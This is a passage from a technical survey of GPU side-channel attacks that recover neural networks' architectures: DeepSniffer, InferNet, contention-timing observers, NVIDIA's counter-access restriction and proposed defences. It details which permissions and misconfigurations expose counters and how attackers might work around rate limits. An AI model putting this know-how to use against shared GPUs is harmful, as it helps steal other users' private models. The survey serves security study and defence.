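- If the operator assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the customer can choose the driver, but no other customer's network is running on that GPU.
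- If several virtual machines share one GPU, each has its own driver, but the host runs one too. The operator controls the host's driver, and NVIDIA supports only certain combinations of the two.

The attack therefore requires the third kind of arrangement, with a host that accepts the old driver and does not block the counters itself.

Downgrading the driver does not work on newer GPUs. NVIDIA introduced the restriction in 2019, before it released the Ampere generation, so no driver from before the restriction supports Ampere or later GPUs such as the A100 and H100. The downgrade remains plausible on older GPUs that are still in service. On newer ones, the spy would need an administrator to have left the counters open, or a source of information other than counters, such as the length of the time slices.

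### Branches, attention and fused kernels

The MLP, ZFNet and VGG-16 are simple chains, in which each layer takes its input from the one before. Many later networks have branches. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, shortcuts carry a layer's output past several others and add it back further on. The GPU may still run the kernels one after another. The spy might recognise the addition, but it cannot tell from the order of operations where the shortcut began.

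Attacks with more detailed measurements can recover these connections. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on specialised neural-network chips that tracks memory addresses. When a layer reads from an address that an earlier layer wrote to, the attacker learns that the two are connected. *Cache Telepathy* recovered shortcuts in networks running on ordinary processors and narrowed the possible architectures for ResNet-50 to 512. The spy in MoSConS sees totals but no addresses, so it would have to infer the connections from the layers' sizes or from familiar designs.

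Wei and colleagues did not test attention layers either. These layers compute how strongly each part of an input, such as a word, should draw on every other part, and they are the core of the transformer networks behind today's language models. They consist largely of matrix multiplications, so an attacker could easily mistake them for fully connected layers. A transformer also repeats nearly identical blocks dozens of times, and the attacker would have to count them accurately. *Energon* (2025) studied transformers using the GPU's power use and temperature, so it does not show whether context switches would be enough.

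Fused kernels are a more direct problem for the chain of models. A compiler can combine a convolution, its bias addition and its activation function into one kernel. This saves time because the intermediate results no longer travel to global memory and back, but it also removes the traffic that separated the three operations. The spy observes one disturbance with a new pattern, and a classifier trained only on the separate operations has no correct label for it. According to *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, earlier machine-learning attacks fail on networks that a compiler such as Apache TVM has optimised in this way.

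The same paper proposes an attack that learns the fusion patterns. It trains a recurrent network on GPU traces of TVM-optimised networks to predict which operations each network contains, then infers their order with another model. Mohammadi and colleagues report that, on ordinary processors too, the *DeepCache* attack could exploit regular patterns that compilers introduce. Fusion makes existing training data useless, but an attacker who can guess the compiler can collect new data.

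## Studies that profile the victim directly

The spy in MoSConS has to infer from disturbances in its own counters what the victim is running. Other studies run a profiler on the victim itself, which gives them information that a spy with normal permissions can't get. The profiler records how long each of the victim's kernels takes and how much data it moves, and some profilers also record the kernel's name.

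These studies estimate how much of a network's architecture can be inferred from a clean trace of the victim. A method that can't distinguish two networks using the victim's full trace is unlikely to do so using a spy's degraded one. But a high score on the full trace doesn't show that a spy could obtain one of similar quality.

### What DeepSniffer measured

The best-known study of this kind is DeepSniffer (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019). *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* describes an attacker with physical access to a device that contains the victim network, such as the computer in a self-driving car. The attacker taps the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, which carries messages when a kernel starts and finishes, and the bus between the GPU and its memory chips, which carries the address of every read and write. The attacker doesn't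 need to read the data itself, so encrypting it would not stop the attack.

The final version, *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020), adds a weaker attacker who learns running times and data volumes, but not addresses, from electromagnetic emissions. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that a spy program on the same GPU could supply the running times.

The researchers ran the victim in PyTorch on a Tesla K40 and used the GPU's performance counters, not a probe or an antenna, to "emulate bus snooping".

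| Measurement | Where the attacker would get it | Where the experiment got it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of each kernel | PCIe link, emissions or a spy program | Performance counters |
| Amount of data each kernel reads and writes | Memory bus or emissions | Performance counters |
| Memory addresses | Memory bus | Not stated |

The paper labels its results "side-channel" and "bus snooping", but these labels only indicate which measurements the classifier received.

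### From kernels to layers

A typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels, according to the 2019 version. NVIDIA's cuDNN library has seven ways to compute a convolution and chooses among them at runtime, so a single convolutional layer can turn into more than ten kernels. An attacker therefore can't find the number of layers by counting kernels.

DeepSniffer describes each kernel by its running time, the amount of data it reads, the amount it writes, and the ratio of its input to its output, taking the previous kernel's output as the input. When memory addresses are available, it also uses the distance to the earliest kernel whose output the current kernel uses. This distance is short for an activation function that follows a convolution, and longer for an addition at the end of a residual network's shortcut.

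Those features are often ambiguous. For example, an activation function such as ReLU and a batch normalisation layer, which rescales values to make training easier, both read an array and write one of the same size. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel separately, they misclassified about 30% on average and more than half in deeper networks.

DeepSniffer uses a method from speech recognition, where a recogniser combines the evidence from each sound with knowledge of which words tend to follow one another. It treats kernels like sounds and layers like words. For example, a fully connected layer rarely comes directly after a convolution, because a single linear operation can compute anything that two in a row can.

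An example with invented numbers shows how much context can help. Suppose a kernel follows a convolution, and its measurements alone give a 55% probability of a fully connected layer and 45% of ReLU. If ReLU follows a convolution 20 times as often as a fully connected layer does, the weights become 0.55 × 1 and 0.45 × 20, and the probability of ReLU rises to 9/9.55, or 94%.

DeepSniffer learns such patterns with an LSTM and connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which handles the mismatch between the number of kernels and the number of layers. The LSTM gives every kernel a probability for each layer type. CTC then merges identical neighbouring labels, so "convolution, convolution, convolution, ReLU, pooling" becomes "convolution, ReLU, pooling". A blank label keeps two separate convolutions from merging.

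Many different labellings of the kernels reduce to the same sequence of layers, and CTC adds up their probabilities. During training, the model minimises this cost:

cost = −log P(true layer sequence | kernel measurements)

If the labellings that reduce to the true sequence have a total probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and it falls to 0.11 if their total probability is 0.9. To analyse a new victim, the decoder extends the most promising partial sequences kernel by kernel and returns the most probable complete sequence.

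The researchers generated 8,500 random networks, trained the model on 80% of them, and validated it on the rest. They then tested it on well-known networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The model had to reconstruct each architecture, because it had no list to choose from.

However, the random networks followed the usual design conventions, such as placing ReLU after a convolution, and a private network that broke these conventions would be harder to recover. The random networks also contained only seven layer types, so the trained model has no label for an attention layer. The researchers write that an attacker could retrain the model with more layer types.

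### How accurate the layer sequences were

| Network | Did the model also use memory addresses? | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | No | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-Large | Yes | 0.144 |

These error rates are low, but a rate of 0.068 still means about 35 corrections for ResNet-152. The network has roughly 500 operations when convolutions, normalisations, activations and additions are counted separately, as they are here. Errors are most frequent in NASNet-Large, a heavily branched network designed by automated search.

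Context helped more as the networks became more complex. On the random networks, a model that ignored context had an error rate of 0.18 for simple chains and 0.5 for the most complex designs. With context, the rate rose only from 0.065 to 0.104.

Hu and colleagues also added random noise to the kernel measurements. As the noise grew from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need exact values. But the noise changed only each kernel's measurements, so the model still received one entry per kernel. A spy that shares the GPU by time slicing may miss short kernels or record several as a single disturbance, and the test didn't cover either problem.

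### Recovering connections and sizes

With memory addresses, DeepSniffer can also work out how the layers connect, much as the attack on specialised neural-network chips does. The weights stay unchanged while a network processes an image, so the only data the GPU writes and later reads back are the layers' outputs. DeepSniffer needs only some of the addresses, since a single overlap between one layer's writes and a later layer's reads is enough to show that the two connect. A spy with only counter totals can't use this step.

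DeepSniffer estimates the size of each layer from the ReLU kernels. On the K40, more than 98% of these kernels' reads missed the cache, so the amount of data they read from memory was almost the same as the size of their input. For the first layer of ResNet-18, the estimate was 803,008 values, compared with a true count of 802,816. The input to ReLU is also the output of the layer before it, so the method can apply these sizes to neighbouring layers.

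This rule depends on the size of the cache. The H100's L2 cache is far larger, so much of a ReLU kernel's input might still be there when the kernel needs it, and the memory traffic would then understate the layer's size.

The last step looks for hyperparameters that fit the estimated sizes. In a convolutional layer, they must satisfy this formula, rounded down where necessary:

output height = (input height + 2 × padding − filter height) / stride + 1

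Padding is the number of rows of zeros added at each edge of the array. VGG-16's second convolution has an input and output height of 224. With a stride of one, a 1×1 filter without padding, a 3×3 filter with a padding of one, and a 5×5 filter with a padding of two all fit these heights, so the sizes alone can't determine which is right.

Hu and colleagues chose at random among the combinations that fitted. They also assumed square arrays and a stride of one, which is wrong for the first two convolutions of ZFNet, for example. So DeepSniffer recovers the order of layers well and their output sizes approximately, but it largely guesses the filter sizes.

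### Whether the recovered architecture helps an attacker

Hu and colleagues tested whether such an imperfect copy would help make adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. In a targeted attack, the classifier must give the wrong label that the attacker chose. An attacker who lacks the victim's weights can train substitute networks, create images that fool them, and try these images on the victim. The images are more likely to fool the victim if the substitutes resemble it.

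The victim was ResNet-18. For each attack, the researchers created images that fooled a group of four substitutes. They started with 100 images from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their own four substitutes shared the layer sequence that DeepSniffer had recovered but used different guessed layer dimensions. None of the four matched ResNet-18 exactly.

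| Substitute networks | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A mixture of four designs, none from the ResNet family | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Networks with the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

The abstract compares 75.9% with the range from 14.6% to 25.5%, which represents an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture. The 43% for the ResNet family is a more informative comparison. Knowing the family raised the success rate by 17.5 percentage points over the best of the unrelated substitutes, and recovering the layer sequence added another 32.9 points. An attacker who could identify only the family would therefore have gained about a third of the total improvement.

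The experiment covered one victim, whose architecture was already public. It didn't include substitutes with the exact architecture of ResNet-18, so it doesn't show how much the wrong dimensions weakened the attack. An attacker could have identified a public network like this one by fingerprinting and then looked up the correct dimensions.

### InferNet: totals instead of a time series

*InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler approach, extending an attack first released in 2023 as EZClone. It uses only summary statistics and ignores the order of the kernels. NVIDIA's profiler, nvprof, runs the victim on ten inputs, one after another, and lists each kernel's name, number of runs, and total, average, shortest and longest running times. It also records power use, temperature, fan speed and clock speeds.

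Kernel totals are enough to distinguish many similar networks. VGG-16 uses ReLU 15 times per image and VGG-19 uses it 18 times. If each use is one kernel, ten images produce 150 ReLU kernels for VGG-16 and 180 for VGG-19. Some kernels occur only in certain networks, so finding one in a profile can also rule out candidates.

The 2023 version had 36 candidates, all of them image classifiers supplied with PyTorch. InferNet's list has 90 entries, 60 from PyTorch and 30 from TensorFlow, including some language models. Because 24 architectures appear once for each framework, the list contains 66 different ones. The classifier was right every time in the main accuracy test, which used the 60 PyTorch models. A random guess would be right 1.7% of the time.

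It needed very little information to do this. In the 2023 experiments, three features were enough for several standard classifiers to identify all 36 networks:

- the total time in a kernel that compares arrays
- the average time per call of a batch normalisation kernel
- the total time in one kind of convolution kernel

One profile per candidate network was also enough for most of the classifiers once the researchers had selected 25 good features. Each profile took about 45 seconds to collect, so an attacker could profile all 36 networks in less than half an hour.

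The classifier could rely on so few recordings because these measurements hardly vary between runs. The researchers kept other processes off the GPU while collecting the 2023 profiles. Another program sharing the GPU would change the kernels' running times, but probably not the victim's kernel names and counts, which an ordinary spy does not get.

The perfect score required the kernel data. With only whole-GPU readings, such as power and temperature, the best classifier in the 2023 version identified 60% of the test profiles, compared with the 3% expected from guessing among 36 networks.

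### Where the 100% accuracy applies

Anwar and colleagues also tested InferNet when the victim or its environment differed from what the attacker had prepared for. They tried several classifiers in each test, and the table shows the best result.

| Difference from the profiled candidates | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten output classes instead of 1,000 | 100% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 100% |
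| Another GPU model | About 75% |
| Another framework | About 58–64% |
| An architecture not on the list | Not tested |

The first two changes are mild. Changing the number of output classes affects only the end of the network. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, but in this test it only set them to zero. PyTorch still multiplies by the zeros, so the GPU does almost the same work as before.

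The result across GPUs depends heavily on the choice of classifier. In the 2023 version, Naive Bayes identified 26 of the 36 networks when the attacker prepared on a Quadro RTX 8000 and the victim ran on a Tesla T4, and 27 when the GPUs were swapped. No other classifier identified more than 16. Several of the others had perfect scores on the training profiles, so an attacker couldn't have known in advance that Naive Bayes would transfer best. Naive Bayes still named the right family for 35 of the 36 networks in both directions.

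Like other fingerprinting attacks, InferNet can only identify architectures on its list of candidates. To add one, an attacker must profile a working copy of it. The researchers argue that companies tend to use established architectures, so a large list will often include the victim's. This is plausible for a company that fine-tunes a public model, but not for one with a private design.

EZClone also requires access that an attacker may not have. The attacker runs a compiled program that contains the victim network, and according to the 2023 paper, nvprof requires administrator rights. The 2026 version assumes a system that lets ordinary users run profilers. Neither experiment involved a spy observing another user's job.

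Someone who has the compiled program may not need a side channel. Liu (2023) describes BTD, a decompiler that takes neural networks compiled for x86 CPUs and recovers their layers, connections, dimensions and nearly identical weights. This is much more than the name of an architecture, but BTD doesn't handle GPU programs.

EZClone also presents a tool that reconstructs architectures from the records of PyTorch's profiler, which include each layer's hyperparameters. The tool recovered every PyTorch image classifier tested. EZClone suggests that an attacker could hide such a recorder in a malicious software library by changing one line of code. That attack would target the victim's software and would work whether or not another process was using the GPU.

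### Networks that a compiler has optimised

DeepSniffer and EZClone both ran their victims in an ordinary framework, where kernels correspond fairly closely to operations. Optimisation often breaks this correspondence. Niu, Guan and colleagues (2021) describe operator fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel, as a key optimisation in TensorFlow, TVM and other frameworks. Compiled networks are also used outside research. Liu (2024) reports that Amazon uses TVM to speed up its machine-learning service.

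VGG-16 has 36 operations, made up of 21 layers and 15 ReLUs. If the compiler fuses each ReLU with the layer before it, 21 operations remain. For the second convolution with one image, this avoids writing 12.8 MB and reading 12.8 MB.

Fusion is a serious problem for DeepSniffer because its size estimates depend on separate ReLU kernels, and its layer model has no label for fused kernels. InferNet would probably have trouble too, since a compiler can remove the batch normalisation kernel, whose running time was one of InferNet's three best features. The drop in accuracy between PyTorch and TensorFlow shows how much its fingerprints depend on the software.

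Hu and colleagues themselves suggested TVM as a possible defence in 2020. The security company Mindgard later reported that TVM's optimisations made attacks like DeepSniffer less effective and the networks faster.

But a compiler that optimises for speed isn't designed to make its output unpredictable. Niu and colleagues point out that existing frameworks usually fuse operations according to fixed patterns. An attacker can learn these patterns by compiling many known networks and recording how they run.

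*Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) profiles the victim directly. The first of its two models uses attention to draw on other parts of the trace when it estimates which operations are present. Earlier methods had trouble learning from optimised networks because their training didn't converge, so the researchers developed a new way to encode the sequences.

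The attack outperformed earlier extraction methods and worked on both convolutional and recurrent networks. However, it recovers only the sequence of layers, so an attacker would need another method to find their dimensions.

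## Who can read the counters on deployed systems

The 2018 spy, MoSConS and InferNet's profiler all depend on performance counters. At the time of the 2018 experiment, any user of an NVIDIA GPU could read the counters for their own programs. Since 2019, NVIDIA's drivers have reserved the counters for administrators by default, so these attacks now depend on how an administrator has set up the machine.

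### How NVIDIA restricted access

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them in October 2018. NVIDIA (2018) responded on 9 November with a notice promising a driver release that would address the problem. CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, lists the flaw as CVE-2018-6260.

The new drivers, version 418.43 for Linux and 419.17 for Windows, came out on 22 February 2019. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) lists other version numbers for older driver branches and for data-center cards. A Tesla card on Linux needed 418.39, for example, or 384.183 if it used the oldest supported branch. A machine with a driver version below 418.43 may therefore still have the fix.

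The February drivers restricted access to the counters only after an administrator changed a driver setting on Linux or chose an option in the NVIDIA Control Panel on Windows. The bulletin says "more action is required" after installation. PC Perspective's *GeForce Driver Updates Contain Security Fixes* (2019) criticised NVIDIA for leaving the option on the insecure setting.

NVIDIA soon reversed the default. On Linux, the change came in the next release, according to NVIDIA's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 418.56*. On Windows, NVIDIA added the option in the second update of its R418 enterprise driver and changed the default in the third. NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* confirms that the current Windows default blocks all non-administrators.

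| Driver | Can ordinary users read counters by default? | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the February 2019 updates | Yes | Nothing |
| 418.43 (Linux), 419.17 (Windows) | Yes | Block access |
| 418.56 (Linux), third R418 update (Windows), and later | No | Allow access |

NVIDIA's current support page lists 418.43 and 419.17 as the first versions in which the restriction affects profiling tools. According to the release notes, these versions made it possible to block ordinary users but did not block them automatically.

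### Why the flaw has two severity scores

NVIDIA gave CVE-2018-6260 a severity score of 2.2 out of 10, which counts as low. Tenable's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), which draws on the US National Vulnerability Database, lists 5.5, or medium. Both scores use version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which assigns a number to each answer on a short list of questions. For a flaw that only leaks information, and only within the system it affects, the formula is:

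score = 6.42 × confidentiality loss + 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

CVSS rounds the result up to one decimal place. NVIDIA's notice gives its answers, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) gives those behind the higher score.

| | NVIDIA's answers | Answers behind the 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local (0.55) | Local (0.55) |
| Attack complexity | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) |
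| Privileges required | Low (0.62) | Low (0.62) |
| User interaction | Required (0.62) | None (0.85) |
| Confidentiality loss | Low (0.22) | High (0.56) |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

The confidentiality rating accounts for most of the difference. Changing only that answer would raise NVIDIA's score from 2.2 to 4.4.

NVIDIA's answer on complexity seems right for the attack on neural networks, since the attacker needs a shared GPU and prior profiling. Its answer on user interaction is harder to defend, because nobody has to be tricked into running a training job.

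The confidentiality loss depends on the attack. The 2018 spy inferred the size of one layer, which is a low loss. With high complexity and no user interaction, that attack would score 2.5. If an attacker recovered a company's private architecture, the loss could reasonably count as high, and the score would be 4.7. The 2018 paper also describes a spy that inferred the timing of keystrokes in a password box, which may have influenced the higher rating.

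The spy does not read the victim's memory in any of the attacks on neural networks, although the official description of the flaw could suggest that it does, because it refers to "access to application data processed on the GPU".

Both scores treat the attack as local, meaning the attacker must run a program on the machine. A web page would not be enough, since Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that WebGL, which web pages use to access the GPU, offered no way to read memory use, counters or precise timings.

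The low score probably made the extra step easy to overlook. The same bulletin covers seven other flaws, all in the Windows driver, with scores from 6.5 to 8.8. PC Perspective told readers that these were the main thing to fix, and installing the driver alone fixed them. TechPowerUp (2019), however, called the counter flaw critical.

### Who has access today

On Linux, only the root user and users with the CAP_SYS_ADMIN permission can read the counters by default, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers a wide range of administrative tasks, far more than a developer needs to profile a program. Since driver version R565, CAP_PERFMON, a narrower permission for performance monitoring, has also been sufficient.

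With version R610, NVIDIA introduced three permissions of its own:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| profiler-context | Reading counters within the user's own context |
| profiler-device | The same, plus counters for the whole GPU |
| trace-device | Recording hardware events across the whole GPU |

An administrator can grant each permission to one user, to a group or to everyone. The permission applies to every GPU the user can access on that machine, because NVIDIA provides no way to limit it to a single GPU.

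The older setting, which either blocks or admits all ordinary users, still works alongside the new permissions. If it admits everyone, all users have full access regardless of the new permissions. An administrator who opened the counters before upgrading to R610 could therefore set individual permissions that have no effect. NVIDIA plans to remove the old setting in a future release.

On Windows, the setting still lets either administrators only or all users read the counters. NVIDIA warns that it may not persist if someone adds or removes a GPU.

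### Why a program's own counters can still leak

Access to counters for the whole GPU is the more obvious danger. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI, these include counters for traffic over the PCIe link to the CPU and over NVLink, which connects GPUs. A contributor to *Gpu-metrics-set not found for GH200*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, points out that such readings cover all jobs on the system. A spy with this access could read totals that include the victim's traffic instead of inferring it from contention, but would still have to separate the victim's traffic from everyone else's.

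Hardware traces could be even more useful. If a device-wide trace records when other users' kernels start and finish, a spy with the trace-device permission could get the kernel running times that DeepSniffer needs, without tapping any hardware.

But a spy can repeat the older attacks without any of this. The 2018 spy and MoSConS used only the counters for their own kernels, which profiler-context allows a program to read. NVIDIA's narrower permission prevents one user from observing another's work directly, but contention still affects what each user measures.

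Treating profiler-context as safe for users who share a GPU and do not trust one another would therefore be a mistake. How well an attack would work with this permission is uncertain, since both experiments predate R610 and used GPUs with much smaller caches than current data-center models. The old attack programs would also need rewriting, because NVIDIA removed CUPTI's original interfaces for events and metrics in CUDA 13.0, though their replacement provides similar measurements.

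### Why administrators lift the restriction

Developers need counters to tell whether a kernel spends its time on arithmetic or on waiting for memory, because a timer shows only the total, such as 5 ms. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's main tool for this purpose, stops with a permission error if the user can't read the counters.

The cloud provider Crusoe has published instructions for removing this error. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (Kambli, last updated in March 2026) uses a machine with an H100 as the example. The administrator changes the driver's configuration and restarts the machine, and then every user can read the counters, including those for memory throughput. The instructions use the older setting, so the administrator can't limit access to the developer who asked for it.

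These instructions do not show that Crusoe exposes its customers to one another. They require administrator rights, and a customer who has those rights usually rents the whole machine. In that case, opening the counters is a risk only if the customer lets several users share its GPUs.

Research clusters face the same decision. In *Why profiler needs root permission?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user asks why a cluster's administrator has refused access to the profiler. The respondent points out that the risk does not arise if the system never assigns the same resources to more than one user at a time. But if an administrator opens the counters on GPUs that serve one user at a time and later introduces time slicing to use them more fully, the old setting becomes a security problem.

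Containers make it harder to limit who can read the counters. Under NVIDIA's instructions, an administrator can either open the counters on the host machine or start the container with extra permissions. Opening them on the host affects every container on it. Extra permissions affect only one container, but if they include CAP_SYS_ADMIN, that container also gains many powers unrelated to profiling.

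Frustrated users may also open the counters to everyone. The thread about the GH200 ends with a user who found the advice unhelpful and got some counters to work this way. The number of shared machines with open counters is unknown, but an administrator can easily open them to everyone while trying to help one developer.

### What ordinary users can still read

The restriction leaves several sources of information available. NVIDIA's *CUPTI ERROR INSUFFICIENT PRIVILEGES* distinguishes profiling, which reads counters, from tracing, which records events such as the start and end of a program's kernels. In CUDA 10.1, the restriction blocked ordinary users from doing either. Since CUDA 10.2, they have been able to trace their programs again, but not profile them.

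| Measurement | Can ordinary users get it by default? | What a spy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Free GPU memory | Yes | When other programs allocate or release memory, and how much |
| GPU utilization, temperature and power | Usually | Whether the GPU is busy, and roughly how hard it is working |
| Start and end times of the user's own kernels | Yes | How much other programs delay them |
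| Counters for the user's own kernels | No | How other programs affect caches and memory traffic |
| Counters for the whole GPU | No | Total traffic, including other programs' |

The drop in free memory when a network loads gives a rough idea of its size. VGG-16's 138 million weights take up 552 MB at four bytes each, so a sudden drop of about that amount could mean that someone has loaded VGG-16 or any other network of similar size. The arrays that hold the layers' outputs also use memory, and how much depends on the batch size.

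NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports utilization as the share of recent time in which at least one kernel was running, averaged over a sixth of a second or longer. A convolution and a pooling layer that each keep the GPU busy would both show 100%, so utilization alone cannot distinguish them. The 2023 version of InferNet showed that combining several such readings helps, but its victim had the GPU to itself. A real spy's own work would affect the same readings.

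Other manufacturers' GPUs also report free memory to ordinary programs. Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed that AMD's do, and noted that AMD offered performance counters on Linux and Windows. They sent a draft of their paper to the security teams at AMD and Intel, but attacked only NVIDIA GPUs, so their results don't show how much a spy could learn about a neural network on an AMD or Intel chip.

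### Limiting how often and how precisely programs can read

NVIDIA's solution allows or denies access to the counters based on who requests it. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had proposed limiting every program, either in how often it could query an interface or in how precise the results would be. They focused on degrading the measurements because they considered it impractical to give each user a separate GPU or to redesign the hardware.

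In tests of identifying websites from free GPU memory, the limits substantially reduced the leak. Those results don't show how well similar limits on counters would protect a network's architecture.

The Facebook password box from the same study shows how lower precision works. The browser allocates 1 MB of GPU memory to draw the box. If the driver rounded free memory down to a multiple of 4 MB, the reported figure would change only when the allocation crossed one of these multiples, about a quarter of the time. The spy would then see a drop of 4 MB and could not tell how much memory the browser had taken.

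Limiting the query rate hides short events. If a program could query free memory only once per second, it would miss about 90% of allocations that last a tenth of a second.

Rounding would do less to hide a neural network, whose allocations are often hundreds of megabytes. Limiting how often a program can read the counters looks more promising. On the hypothetical GPU used earlier to estimate VGG-16's running times, a forward pass with 32 images takes about 100 ms. A spy limited to one reading every 100 ms would get a single total for nearly the whole network, but MoSConS needs separate readings for each layer.

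An attacker could in principle get around this because training repeats the same sequence of layers, and each reading would begin at a slightly different point in it. By comparing readings that cover slightly different stretches, the attacker could estimate what happened in the part where they differ. The spy would need to run for much longer, and small variations between iterations would make the estimates less precise.

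Limits on how often or how precisely the counters can be read also hinder developers, who need that detail for the same reason a spy does. Restricting access by user avoids this problem, since an administrator can give trusted developers full detail.

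## Measuring contention for memory and caches without counters

An administrator can stop ordinary users from reading performance counters, but not from timing their own work. A program that requests data from memory at a steady rate slows down when another program uses the same memory, so its speed roughly measures the other program's demand. Researchers have used this method to identify known networks, recover layer sequences and compare layers of different sizes. The observer ran on the victim's GPU in only one of the three main experiments.

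### Using a program's own speed as the instrument

The observer repeats a fixed piece of work and records how long each repetition takes. Suppose each repetition moves 20 MB and takes 0.4 ms on an otherwise idle machine, a rate of 50 GB/s. The victim then starts a layer that needs a lot of data. Both programs' requests queue at the same memory controller, so the observer's next repetition takes 0.5 ms and its rate drops to 40 GB/s. The rate recovers when the victim reaches a layer that mostly does arithmetic. The observer's rates over time show how the victim's demand for memory bandwidth changes.

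The observer can time single reads instead of moving data in bulk, starting each read only after the previous one has finished. Contention then appears as higher latency.

An observer can measure cache contention in two ways. Prime and probe requires the observer to first find an eviction set, a group of addresses that all map to the same cache set. *WebGPU-SPY* (2024), a study of attacks launched from a web page, describes a coarser method called a cache occupancy channel, in which the observer fills and re-reads the whole cache.

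The observer's timed requests have to reach hardware that the victim also uses, because the victim can't slow down reads from the observer's private cache. Each measurement also has to be short compared with the time the victim takes to run a layer. These requirements conflict because an array too large for the private cache takes longer to read. The measured time also combines every cause of delay into one number, while counters record reads, writes and cache misses separately.

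The three main experiments placed the observer in different parts of the machine:

| Where the observer ran | What it shared with the victim | What it timed |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's GPU, in another virtual machine | The whole GPU | A small kernel that reads, squares and writes a number |
| The CPU of the same chip | Main memory and its controller | Copying one array to another |
| Another GPU in the same server | The L2 cache of the victim's GPU | Reading data stored on the victim's GPU |

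### Two virtual machines on one GPU

In *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) used an Intel HD530, a GPU built into a desktop processor. Intel's software gave each of two virtual machines its own virtual GPU, with a separate driver and memory. Virtual machines typically can't read the physical GPU's counters, so the researchers measured kernel running times instead.

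The spy's kernel picked a random element of an array, squared it and wrote the result back. The spy timed 1,000 runs of this kernel in a row while the victim classified images with AlexNet, VGG-16 or one of three versions of GoogLeNet. The researchers recorded 1,000 of these sequences for each network and held back 200 of them for testing. They calculated more than 1,200 statistics from each sequence, including the mean, skew and kurtosis, and kept the 400 most useful.

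A random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier both identified the network correctly every time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Naive Bayes had an F1 score of 0.90, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, had only 0.50. The same spy could also tell an idle desktop from a video and a game, with an F1 score of 0.95. Networks may have been easier to identify because they repeat the same work for every image.

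This is fingerprinting from a list of five candidates, though Liu and colleagues describe it as extracting the model. The candidates also differ a lot in size. The researchers observed that the GoogLeNet versions put a much heavier load on the GPU than the other two networks, so the overall level of contention was probably enough to separate some candidates without any information about individual layers. A list with many similar networks, such as members of the VGG family, would be a harder test.

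The experiment didn't include noise from a third program. The GPU had only enough memory for two virtual GPUs, one for the spy and one for the victim. On a busier machine, a third user's work would affect the same timings, and they wouldn't show whose work had slowed the spy down.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from contention for memory. Intel's software gives the whole GPU to each virtual machine in turn, so a long running time could mean the spy's kernel was waiting for its turn. Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to competition for memory and computing units, but they didn't measure these separately from the waiting time. The identification works either way, but the result is weaker evidence about memory contention.

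### The CPU and GPU of one chip

On many phones and small computers, the CPU and GPU share main memory. In the master's thesis *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks*, Cieslewicz (2022) exploits this on NVIDIA's Xavier AGX, a small computer for uses such as robotics. The observer is an ordinary CPU program, such as an app from an app store, and has no access to the GPU.

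The observer repeatedly copies one array to another. On this chip, arrays smaller than about 8 MB stayed mostly in the CPU's caches, while increasing the size beyond 12 MB added little memory traffic. Cieslewicz chose 13 MB and used two CPU cores, which together generated about 49 GB/s of traffic. Each measurement took 0.7 ms on average.

The observer takes readings fast enough for most convolutions but too slowly for pooling. In VGG-19, a convolution lasted 3.47 ms on average, long enough for about five readings. A pooling layer averaged 0.29 ms, less than half the time one reading takes.

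Repeating the measurements made up for some of this. Cieslewicz recorded several hundred traces of each network and gave the classifier 150 of them at once. The readings fall at slightly different points in each trace, so together the traces contain information about a pooling layer that a single trace might miss. Most of the improvement came from the first 25 traces. On a measure that allows for small shifts in time, traces of two different networks were about 12 times as far apart as repeated traces of the same network.

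The classifier was based on a speech-recognition model and used an LSTM and CTC, as DeepSniffer did. To train and test it, Cieslewicz generated 400 random networks with layer sizes and groupings typical of VGG and ResNet, and kept 20 for the final test. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler optimised each network and fused some of its layers, and the victim then ran it on batches of eight images. The classifier had no list of networks to choose from, so this was reconstruction.

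| Test networks | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 random networks | 0.025 |
| VGG-16 | 0.136 |
| VGG-19 | 0.080 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.170 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.100 |

The abstract reports an average layer error rate of 5%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The average is 4% if each of the 24 networks counts equally, 10% if each row does, and 12% for the four well-known networks alone. Those four better indicate how the attack would perform on a real design, because the random networks in the test came from the same generator as the training data.

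For VGG-16, the error rate amounts to three corrections in a sequence of 22 entries. Errors were more common in the later layers, which run faster and so produce fewer readings.

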